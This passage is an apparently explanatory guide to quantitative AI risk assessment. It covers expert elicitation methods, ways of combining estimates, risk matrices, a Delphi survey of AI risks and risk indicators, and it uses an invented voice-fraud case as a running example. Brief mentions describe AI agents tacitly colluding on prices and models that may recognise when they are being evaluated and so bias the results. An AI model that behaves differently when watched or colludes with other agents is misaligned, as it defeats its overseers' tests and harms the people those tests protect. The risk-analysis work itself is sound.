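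Agent-based simulation also suits cases in which the actors are AI systems. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study harms that arise when AI agents interact and that nobody could deduce by examining each agent alone. In one scenario, agents trade power in an electricity market. Agents that copy one another's trades could make prices swing sharply, and agents could also keep prices high without agreeing to. The paper identifies these dangers with written scenarios and diagrams, which can show how a harm might occur but not how often. A simulation could estimate the frequency, but the estimate would depend on the rules the modeller wrote for the agents.

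### When to model interactions

Infrastructure engineers have made a strong case for modelling interactions. In *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026) argue that Kaplan and Garrick's three questions assume a system with clear boundaries and traceable consequences. They would also ask over what period the risk unfolds, how action might change the system, what assumptions the model rests on, and for whom the risk matters.

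Logan and colleagues classify methods by the kind of consequence they can assess. An estimate of direct damage is enough to work out the cost of replacing several bridges destroyed by a tsunami. It isn't enough for a power cut that stops water treatment, hospitals, transport and communications, since each disruption can delay recovery from the others. Logan and colleagues warn that drawing the boundary of an analysis too narrowly may lead to measures that make matters worse, because the model leaves out how people will respond.

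The main argument against modelling these dependencies is the shortage of data. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that greater complexity was justified when evidence on AI risks is so sparse and biased. Detailed models need more numbers, and if many of those are guesses, the result can look accurate while depending heavily on them. Modelling a dependence can also add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. A simple model with a known flaw may then be more useful than a complex one whose flaws are hard to find.

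Analysts can often include the most important dependence between steps without modelling every pair of steps. Suppose a pathway has ten yes-or-no steps that all depend on whether the firm is careless. Estimating each step's probability and every pairwise correlation would take 55 numbers. A network in which the firm's carelessness influences all ten steps needs 21. This simplification works only if the analysts have identified the right shared cause and the steps have little else in common.

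They can also work out how much dependence could matter before collecting any data on it. If they know only that the probability of clerks ordering the payment is 0.35 and the probability of nobody stopping it is 0.25, the probability of both is between 0 and 0.25, so the yearly loss is between nothing and $480 million. If the regulator would make the same decision anywhere in that range, the analysts can leave the dependence out and say so.

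Accounting for dependence often does change the decision. Suppose the regulator must choose between the voluntary call-back rule, which only careful firms would adopt, and a training scheme that makes every clerk one-fifth less likely to order the payment. The model that assumes independence predicts savings of $43 million from the rule and $34 million from the training, while the model with two kinds of firm predicts $31 million from the rule and $57 million from the training. Because the two models favour different measures, it would be worth paying for a survey to find out how many firms are careless and how badly they do at each step.

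The workshop participants recommended a similar approach, keeping several models with different assumptions and seeing where they disagree. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted better, but there are few outcomes for weighting AI risk models this way. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on how the options rank may matter more to a decision maker than agreement on the total. But two models that rank the options alike may still share a mistake, particularly if the same team built both from the same data.

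## Getting estimates from experts

Banks' records provide some of the numbers the fraud calculations need, such as the share of fraudulent payments that nobody stops. But no record shows how many calls a criminal group will make next year with software that went on sale last month. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that when a decision is critical and data are absent or uninformative, practitioners turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts.

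### When to ask, and what to show first

Elicitation is slow and expensive, so analysts have to choose which quantities to use it for. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on healthcare decisions, see little need for it when existing data already establish a quantity. It may also be useless when experts know too little to narrow the range, as with the infection rate of a new virus. Similarly, in their cyber work, Murray and colleagues don't ask experts how much AI would help with a step that attackers already complete more than 85 per cent of the time without it.

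A test sometimes gives a better estimate than expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI risk analysts rely on elicitation partly to make up for weak evaluations, and warn that this can shift the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. In the fraud case, a security firm could use a cloned voice to call companies that had agreed to a trial, and count how many clerks order a payment.

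Experts need evidence before they answer. Murray and colleagues give them historical rates, incident reports and accounts of similar cases, and according to Jackson and colleagues, experts struggle to give informed judgments without such data. But a figure can also become an anchor, from which people adjust too little. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to predict events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and supplied past data only where the data were public and the question would otherwise have been unclear. Few experts on AI risks know both the technology and the crime, so the regulator's analysts would do better to supply the evidence. They can limit anchoring by showing several past cases instead of one average, and by keeping their own estimate to themselves.

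Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would accept numbers without question. They gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one person working in his own field.

The wording of the question matters as much as the evidence. "How likely is a clerk to be fooled?" doesn't specify the clerk, the attacker or the period. A better version is: "Suppose that during the next twelve months an organised group uses a cloned voice to request a payment from 100 payments clerks at medium-sized firms. How many will order the payment?"

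Choosing the panel by reputation is risky because, as research reviewed by Hemming and colleagues shows, years of experience, education and peer recommendations often fail to predict who will estimate well. An expert also has to apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar case and express it in numbers. The regulator might therefore invite a bank's fraud investigator, a police officer, an engineer who builds voice software, a payments manager and a forecaster with a good record, and give them some practice with probabilities.

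### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of how their answers compare with the group's, and answer again. They have no other contact, so a senior expert can't persuade the others in discussion. The rounds traditionally continue until the experts agree, but researchers have set the threshold for consensus anywhere from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. Soares and colleagues describe a European Food Safety Authority version that needs no threshold because it fixes the number of rounds and averages the final answers. Delphi works well with large panels; one study of AI risks had 272 experts.

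The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation among the experts. They first study the question and answer in private. A facilitator then shows them the range of answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. The experts answer again in private, without having to agree, and the analysts combine these second answers by formula.

Each answer has four parts. For the number of calls that a group with AI makes in a year, the analysts would ask:

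- What is the lowest plausible number?
- What is the highest plausible number?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

People who give a best guess first tend to choose a range close around it. Asking for the limits first makes them consider how things could turn out very differently. Asking how confident they are in their range lets analysts convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose one expert gives a lower limit of 100, an upper limit of 500, a best guess of 200 and a confidence of 50 per cent. To turn this into an 80 per cent range, analysts commonly multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6, which gives a range of 40 to 680.

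Murray and colleagues ask for each quantity at about five levels of AI capability, describing each level by the hardest benchmark task that the AI can solve. A model with ten quantities then needs 200 answers from each expert in each round. To prevent fatigue, they let experts answer in their own time over a longer period. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a judgment, in which an expert learns that a model can solve a particular hacking exercise and raises by 5 per cent their estimate of the chance that attackers succeed in writing malicious software.

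In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, experts first give their own judgments, and a facilitator then helps them agree on one probability distribution. If they still disagree, they consider what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them all. Soares and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians used this method to estimate survival beyond the trial period for patients with a blood cancer who received a new treatment.

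According to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent session. Soares and colleagues think the consensus stage needs an experienced facilitator, and they warn that seeking consensus can produce a range that is too narrow. If one expert expects 20 calls per group and another expects 5,000, a group that settles on "100 to 400" leaves out the most important information for the regulator, which is how widely the experts disagree.

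### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analysts know the answers to these "seed" questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Soares and colleagues mention a study of future antibiotic resistance that used ten seed questions, all about resistance rates in earlier years.

Hemming and colleagues separate three qualities that such questions can reveal. Accuracy is how close the best guess comes to the truth. Calibration is how often the truth falls inside the expert's range, so someone who gives 80 per cent ranges should be right about 8 times in 10. Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are. An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be of much use, which is why Cooke's score combines calibration with informativeness:

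weight ∝ calibration score × informativeness score

In the usual form, an expert gives three values for each seed question, which she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the truth should land in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The analysts measure how far the actual shares *s* depart from the expected shares *p*:

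d = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

For *N* questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*Nd*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck.

Suppose a cautious expert answers ten seed questions, and the true values fall in her four bins 0, 5, 5 and 0 times. Her *d* is 0.105 and her calibration score is 0.55. A bolder expert gives much narrower ranges, and the true values fall in his bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. His *d* is 0.751 and his score is about 0.002. Even if his ranges count as twice as informative, she receives about 99 per cent of the combined weight. Overconfidence greatly reduces an expert's weight in this model, and analysts usually set a minimum calibration score below which the weight is zero.

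The evidence for weighting is fairly good. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which performance-based weights further improved the group's judgments. Such reviews mostly have to score the weighted answers on the seed questions, because the outcomes the studies set out to estimate often remain unknown.

The main difficulty is finding good seed questions. They have to resemble the real question, and for AI risks even the nearest questions with known answers may not resemble it closely. An expert who knows last quarter's fraud figures may have no special insight into next year's voice software. Soares and colleagues add that weighting can give the most influence to someone who is well informed but biased, such as a consultant who sells fraud detection.

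Luck matters too when there are only ten questions. A perfectly calibrated expert has about a 1 in 10 chance that exactly two answers fall outside her ranges, both on the same side. That alone would cut the cautious expert's score from 0.55 to 0.30 or less, and so reduce her weight by almost half or more.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | Final answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Summaries between rounds | Agreement, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | Experts can't question one another's reasoning |
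| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average, usually with equal weights | Nothing discounts a poor estimator unless analysts add test questions |
| SHELF | Discussion with a facilitator | One distribution that the group accepts | Agreement can hide real differences |
| Cooke's model | None required | Average weighted by test scores | Good test questions are scarce |

Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for choosing between these procedures in healthcare, and there is even less evidence for AI. IDEA with equal weights, which Murray and colleagues use, is a sensible default because it keeps disagreement visible and needs no seed questions. Analysts who have good seed questions can calculate the result with both equal and performance-based weights and report whether it changes.

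Analysts should record the method they use to get estimates from experts. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. Expert opinion was used in 23 of them, for a total of 173 quantities, but only 4 appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

### Combining five answers

When analysts don't seek consensus, they need a formula to combine the experts' answers into one. Suppose the regulator's five experts give these estimates, again invented, for an organised group that uses AI.

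- Chance that a clerk believes the caller and orders the payment: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.80
- Calls per group per year: 20, 60, 200, 900, 5,000

The analysts could combine the answers using the mean, the median (the middle answer) or the geometric mean, which for five numbers is the fifth root of their product. The geometric mean treats the step from 20 to 200 as equal to the step from 200 to 2,000, so it suits quantities on which people's estimates differ by multiples. It doesn't suit probabilities directly, because the results may not add up to 1. For example, the geometric mean of the chances that the clerk pays is 0.31, and that of the chances that she refuses is 0.54, which add up to only 0.85. Analysts can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that she pays divided by the chance that she refuses) and converting the result back to a probability.

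The table shows the yearly loss when the analysts change one input and keep everything else as it was in the $168 million estimate.

| Formula | Chance that the clerk pays | Yearly loss | Calls per group | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.35 | $168 million | 200 | $168 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 (from the odds) | $174 million | 255 | $214 million |
| Mean | 0.39 | $187 million | 1,236 | $1.04 billion |

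The choice of formula for combining the experts' answers hardly matters for the probability, because no answer can exceed 1. The number of calls has no upper limit, and using the mean instead of the median makes the estimated loss six times as large.

The regulator asked for the expected loss, which favours using the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the possible losses are $17 million, $50 million, $168 million, $756 million and $4.2 billion, and their average is $1.04 billion. The median leaves out the 1 in 5 chance of a $4.2 billion loss. But one expert's estimate makes up 81 per cent of the total, so the mean is unusable if that expert misread the question.

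Another advantage of the mean is that its error can never exceed the experts' average error, but the mean can still be further from the truth than most of them. Suppose the true number turns out to be 300 calls. The mean's error is then 936, which is below the experts' average error of 1,184, but four of the five experts are closer to the truth than the mean.

Before choosing a formula, the analysts should find out why the answers differ. If each of 300 groups made 5,000 calls a year, as one expert estimated, the total would be 1.5 million. In a country with 50,000 medium-sized firms, each firm would receive 30 calls and lose money about twice a year, and someone would surely have noticed signs of losses that frequent. When asked, the expert might explain that she was picturing software that makes the calls by itself, whereas the question was about live callers. If she then changes her answer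 to 800, the mean falls to 396 and the loss to $333 million. Her original figure belongs in a separate scenario for automated calls, which may still concern the regulator.

Sometimes the choice of formula doesn't affect the decision. If the call-back rule costs banks $60 million a year and prevents 60 per cent of losses, it is worth adopting under all three formulas, even with the experts' original answers. The regulator should also know that the rule would not pay for itself if either of the two lowest estimates of calls were correct.

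The analysts also have to decide how to combine answers to different questions. An expert who expects powerful voice tools will probably give high figures for both the calls and the clerk's mistakes. If the five experts' answers rank in the same order on both questions, multiplying each expert's two answers and then averaging the results gives a loss of $2.18 billion. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying the averages gives $1.16 billion. Murray and colleagues preserve the links between an expert's answers with a simulation that, in each run, picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's answers.

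### Who estimates well

Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 quantities that reef monitoring would later reveal, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles, so the experts' answers could be checked. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and both improved after discussion, partly because it cleared up ambiguous wording. These were short-term questions in a field with regular measurements, so the result is better evidence for the procedure than for the accuracy of any forecast about AI.

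In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI and biological weapons, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer together.

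Some of the shorter forecasts have since come due, and the institute published the results in 2025. Four were about AI, covering how well systems would score on three benchmarks and when one would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On average, specialists had given about a 25 per cent chance to the four outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters about 10 per cent. AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, which specialists had given a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 2 per cent.

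Across all the questions that had come due, however, neither group was clearly more accurate. People's accuracy on these questions also wasn't correlated with their estimates of extinction risk. The four AI questions aren't independent tests, because unexpectedly fast progress would push all the answers in the same direction. The results therefore give analysts a reason to distrust low forecasts of AI capability, but little evidence about how often capability leads to catastrophe.

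A mixed panel makes use of both specialist knowledge and forecasting skill. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought good general forecasters could match specialists on some questions, but doubted they could on highly technical ones. Murray and colleagues have specialists make the estimates and superforecasters question their reasoning.

### Language models as simulated experts

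Few specialists understand both AI and fraud, or both AI and biology, so some researchers ask a language model to give estimates in the role of an expert. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity professionals, including a specialist in simulated attacks on large companies. For each profile, the model analysed the benchmark task and then produced an estimate with reasons. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

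The estimates were coherent in several ways. They rose with the difficulty of the task that the imagined AI could solve, and they changed sensibly when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the strength of the defence. When two benchmarks tested similar abilities, the estimated effects of AI differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The trend also closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the two groups disagreed, so matching one of them doesn't establish accuracy. In a larger comparison on cyber risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, though they varied less.

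Results from other fields are also mixed. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method that uses a language model to write starting probability distributions for statistical models. Specialists can then improve the distributions by adding what they know in ordinary sentences. This could help where data are scarce, but its developers tested it on structured tasks with clearly defined quantities, such as classifying patients, and "the chance that a clerk is afraid to refuse" is much vaguer. Selby and colleagues found that language models could produce useful starting distributions but favoured well-documented settings, and that different models gave inconsistent answers. In the fraud case, a model has probably been trained on far more text about American companies than about firms in a small country with its own banking customs.

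Five profiles of one model are also not five independent experts. If its training data contain too few reports of failed frauds, every profile may overestimate the clerk's chance of being fooled, and averaging their answers will not remove the error. The small spread between the answers will make the estimate look more certain than it is. Using models from several developers would only partly help, because the models learn from much of the same text.

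Using an AI system to estimate the risks of AI creates a further difficulty, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity", because the system making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. If developers poorly understand how such systems fail, the training data will reflect that, and so will the estimates. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, which could bias the results in ways that are hard to detect. The problem is much smaller for phone fraud, where banks can eventually compare the estimate with recorded thefts, than for a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

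Language models are still useful for work that people can check. The regulator's analysts could test their questionnaire on one before the panel meets. If two simulated experts give very different answers because they interpret a question differently, the analysts can rewrite it. They could also use a model to estimate inputs that barely affect the total, and ask the panel only about the number of calls. Officials may be reluctant to rely on simulated experts for that number, because a model's stated reasons may not show how it arrived at its estimate. A bank that objects to the call-back rule can question a human expert about her reasons and experience.

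## Ranking risks and choosing what to monitor

The regulator's analysts now have an estimate of the losses from live calls with cloned voices. But banks face many other risks, and the regulator can't study and regulate all of them at once. The analysts have to rank the risks, and the ranking depends on the rule they use.

### Four ranking rules

Suppose they compare three risks, with invented figures:

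| Risk | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing over $5 billion in a year | Loss prevented per dollar spent on the best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices on live calls | $168 million | Almost none | $1.70 |
| A fault in voice-checking software that most banks share | $80 million | 1% | $1 |
| Chatbots that give bank customers bad advice | $30 million | Almost none | $10 |

ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This rule suits losses that recur and that victims can absorb, because good years then make up for bad ones.

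A fault in the shared software might cost $8 billion and bankrupt several banks, and later good years wouldn't bring them back. A regulator most worried about such failures can rank risks by the chance that losses will exceed a set limit, which puts the software at the top. But this rule treats losses of $6 billion and $60 billion as equal, and ignores a loss just under the limit.

Ranking by ease of reduction puts the chatbots first, since spending $2 million on testing them would prevent $20 million of losses. But more testing wouldn't prevent much more than that, whereas the call-back rule costs $60 million and prevents about $100 million of losses. The ratio of losses prevented to money spent matters most when the regulator can't afford both.

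Analysts can also rank risks by the value of further information, which depends on whether it could change a decision. The five experts' estimates of the number of calls implied yearly losses from $17 million to $4.2 billion, a 250-fold range. On average the call-back rule saves far more than it costs, so without better data the regulator would adopt it. If it knew that one of the two lowest estimates was right, it would drop the rule and avoid wasting about $50 million or $30 million, depending on the estimate. Each of these two estimates has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, and the other three would not change the decision, so knowing the true number of calls is worth at most $16 million a year.

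The decision about the software fault is closer. Suppose the chance of a fault is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent a year, and that requiring banks to use a second supplier would cost $40 million and halve the loss. On average the requirement breaks even. If an audit could show which chance was correct, the regulator would impose the requirement only if it was 2 per cent, and would gain $20 million a year on average. Research on the software is therefore worth more than research on the calls, although the expected loss from the software fault is less than half as large.

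### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix of likelihood and severity, like the one Novelli and colleagues used for the AI Act. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox measured a risk as its probability multiplied by its loss, and proved that these matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a risk matrix has a severity band of $10 million to $50 million. In that band, risks with a likelihood below 20 per cent are "medium" and those above it are "high".

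- Risk A has a 19 per cent chance of costing $49 million, an expected loss of $9.3 million. Its grade is medium.
- Risk B has a 21 per cent chance of costing $11 million, an expected loss of $2.3 million. Its grade is high.

Moving the boundary between likelihood bands doesn't prevent ranking errors. Risks just either side of any boundary have almost equal likelihoods, but their losses can still fall anywhere within the loss band. An analyst can therefore always find a large loss on the lower-graded side and a small loss on the higher-graded side. Every matrix with more than one grade has such a boundary. Narrower bands make the errors smaller but don't remove them.

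Cox used this argument to derive a minimum rule for designing a risk matrix. No top-grade cell may share an edge with a bottom-grade cell if every top-grade risk is to be larger than every bottom-grade risk. A matrix that follows this rule can still misplace risks with grades in between.

The errors are worst when likely harms are mild and severe ones are rare. A matrix might split probability at 50 per cent and loss at $50 million, rating a risk "low" if it is below both thresholds and "medium" if it is above only one. A 10 per cent chance of losing $65 million is then medium, with an expected loss of $6.5 million, while a 40 per cent chance of losing $35 million is low, with an expected loss of $14 million. If the percentage and the number of millions add up to 75 for every risk, as they do here, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Cox called matrices "worse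 than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would do better. Lists of AI risks often have this pattern, with frequent small frauds and rare disasters.

Cox also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can still show a committee a long list of risks on one page, as long as analysts keep the underlying estimates and use them to rank risks that compete for the same money.

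### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

Earlier surveys mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 separate risks, using the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The researchers ran Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025, and showed participants one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

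For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and for a scenario in which both take new "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

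Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, the average estimates fell for all 24 risks, but none went below 5 per cent and five stayed above 10 per cent. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
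|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to release AI systems before they are safe. The other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations were environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

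The top five severity scores are too close together to rank, and their confidence intervals overlap. Averaging is also a questionable way to rank risks, for much the same reason as a matrix. It treats the five levels as equal steps, although "substantial" harm means up to 99 deaths and "severe" harm up to a million. A risk that is certain to be severe averages 4, and so does one that is equally likely to be substantial or catastrophic, but only the second has a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a million people.

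The order changed when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the choices of 26.8 per cent, and power centralisation among those of 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may respond to prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale omits. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers directly. An organisation that ranked risks only by severity would probably neglect overreliance.

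The study provides little evidence about how easy each risk is to reduce. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. But the experts did not rate any particular measure, and the mitigation scenario was described so briefly that each expert had to imagine their own set of policies. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to fall.

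Experts also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. They generally considered AI users and the affected public highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A ranking made by developers alone could therefore give too little weight to harms that fall mainly on other people.

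### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several reasons for caution. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated only their own areas, where they may be especially concerned. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and most of the panel came from Europe and North America. The participants were specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and in the 2022 tournament specialists gave extinction from AI a far higher chance than superforecasters did.

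The severity levels are also uneven. If a government valued each death at only $1 million, a million deaths would count as a $1 trillion loss, ten times the $100 billion financial threshold for catastrophe. A global democratic collapse might be worse than either. In a pilot, the researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion because some existing harms already exceeded it. But they left the upper limit for "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

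MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, reports that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe over five years, and argues that most risk-governance frameworks would call this intolerable. If the chance is constant, 10 per cent over five years is about 2 per cent a year, which is high for a catastrophe. But the paper itself describes the figures as averages of expert belief, uses 10 per cent only as a reference level, and warns that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence that the true probability is above 10 per cent for any particular risk.

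The 18 figures also can't be added to give a single probability, since they sum to at least 180 per cent. The sum implies that on average at least 1.8 of the 18 risks would become catastrophic, but one event could account for several of them.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how far the 18 risks overlap. If they were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent, leaving an 85 per cent chance of at least one. Some of the probabilities are higher than 10 per cent, so independence implies a chance of at least 85 per cent. If the risks overlapped completely, so that the others became catastrophic only when the most likely one did, the chance would be 21.5 per cent.

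Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. Their categories overlap by design. If a developer rushed out a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could be counted under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. To find the overall chance, researchers would have to ask the panel directly how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe by 2030.

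### Ranking the safeguards

A ranking of risks doesn't settle which safeguard to adopt. For the live calls, the regulator considers a stricter call-back rule, under which a bank has to speak to a second employee. The rule would cut the chance that nobody stops the payment from 0.25 to 0.05 and leave $33.6 million of the $168 million loss. A police operation that halved the number of criminal groups would leave $84 million. If they cost the same, the rule is clearly better. Suppose instead that the rule costs $70 million a year and the police operation $30 million:

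| Choice | Remaining loss | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $168 million | $0 | $168 million |
| Police operation | $84 million | $30 million | $114 million |
| Stricter call-back rule | $33.6 million | $70 million | $103.6 million |
| Both | $16.8 million | $100 million | $116.8 million |

The police operation prevents more loss per dollar than the rule ($2.80 against $1.92), but the rule gives the lowest total of losses and safeguard spending. Adopting both gives a higher total than adopting either alone, because the police operation prevents only another $16.8 million once the rule is in force. Analysts who rank safeguards one at a time will miss this overlap.

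The ranking also depends on how well the rule works. If it cut the last probability only to 0.07, the total would be $117 million and the police operation would be the better choice. The police operation may also achieve less than expected, because if the number of groups grows by 2 per cent a month, as in the earlier calculation, 150 groups will become about 190 within a year. The regulator needs to find out soon after it acts whether either assumption is wrong.

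### Choosing key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that analysts use as indirect evidence of a risk's level. Total losses make a poor one, because by the time banks have reported them the money has gone. Useful indicators change earlier, and each corresponds to a number in the model:

| Number in the model | Possible indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Sellers of voice tools and phone lists on criminal forums | Groups may move to private channels |
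| Calls per group | Suspicious calls that a sample of firms records | Firms miss the calls that sound genuine |
| Chance that a clerk pays | Share of clerks who pay in trial calls | Firms that agree to a trial may be unusually careful |
| Chance that nobody stops the payment | Share of test payments that get past the call-back | Bank staff may be more alert if they expect tests |

Linking an indicator to the model lets the regulator see how much a change in it matters. Analysts can't update the estimate from a news report that voice tools have become "30 per cent more realistic" until someone finds out whether more clerks pay. They should spend most on indicators for numbers that could reverse a decision, such as the failure rate of the call-backs. The people whose performance an indicator measures shouldn't be the only ones who report it.

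The most common indicators for AI developers are benchmark scores, which Murray and colleagues link to the steps of cyber attacks. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers might game the tests or under-report results. Companies' scores are also hard to compare without a standard reporting format.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to show further progress. Suppose researchers measure voice-cloning tools by asking listeners to tell cloned voices from real ones. Once listeners are right only half the time, they are guessing, and no later tool can do better on the test. Yet a later tool might respond faster or answer unexpected questions, so more clerks would pay scammers while the score stayed the same. A score near the maximum should therefore count as a minimum estimate of the capability.

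Analysts can prepare for benchmark saturation by introducing a harder test before models score near the maximum on the old one and running both for a while to see how the scores correspond. Workshop participants wanted benchmarks that fit specific risk scenarios. Jackson and colleagues welcome a shift towards open-ended tests in realistic settings, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks.

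### Setting triggers and updating

A trigger is a level at which someone has agreed in advance to act. Suppose the regulator decides to cap first payments to new accounts if expected losses exceed $250 million a year. In the model, the loss rises in proportion to each input, so it would reach $250 million if the chance that a clerk pays rose from 0.35 to 0.52, or if the number of calls rose by 49 per cent.

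Separate triggers for each indicator would miss a combination of smaller changes. If the clerk's probability rose to 0.45 and calls increased by 20 per cent, neither would reach its limit, but the expected loss would be $259 million. The analysts should feed all the indicators into the model and set the trigger on the total expected loss.

The trigger also has to allow for delay. If the cap takes six months to introduce and expected losses are growing by 3 per cent a month, the regulator has to start when they reach about $209 million. Chance alone can easily make the result of a 100-call trial 10 percentage points too high or too low, and halving that error takes about 400 calls. If a false alarm would be expensive, the regulator can respond to a high reading with a larger trial before imposing the cap.

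As results arrive, the analysts can update the model the same way they combined an expert's opinion with real cases. Suppose they treat the original probability of 0.35 as equivalent to 40 cases, in 14 of which the clerk paid, and a new trial finds that 50 of 100 clerks pay. The updated probability is (14 + 50) ÷ 140, or 0.457, and the expected loss is $219 million, which is past the trigger.

This calculation assumes that old and new evidence are equally relevant, which is doubtful when the tools change every few months. The analysts could halve the weight of the original estimate, which would raise the probability to 0.475 and the loss to $228 million. They must use judgment to decide how quickly old evidence should lose weight, so they should choose the rate before they see the new results.

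### What incident records leave out

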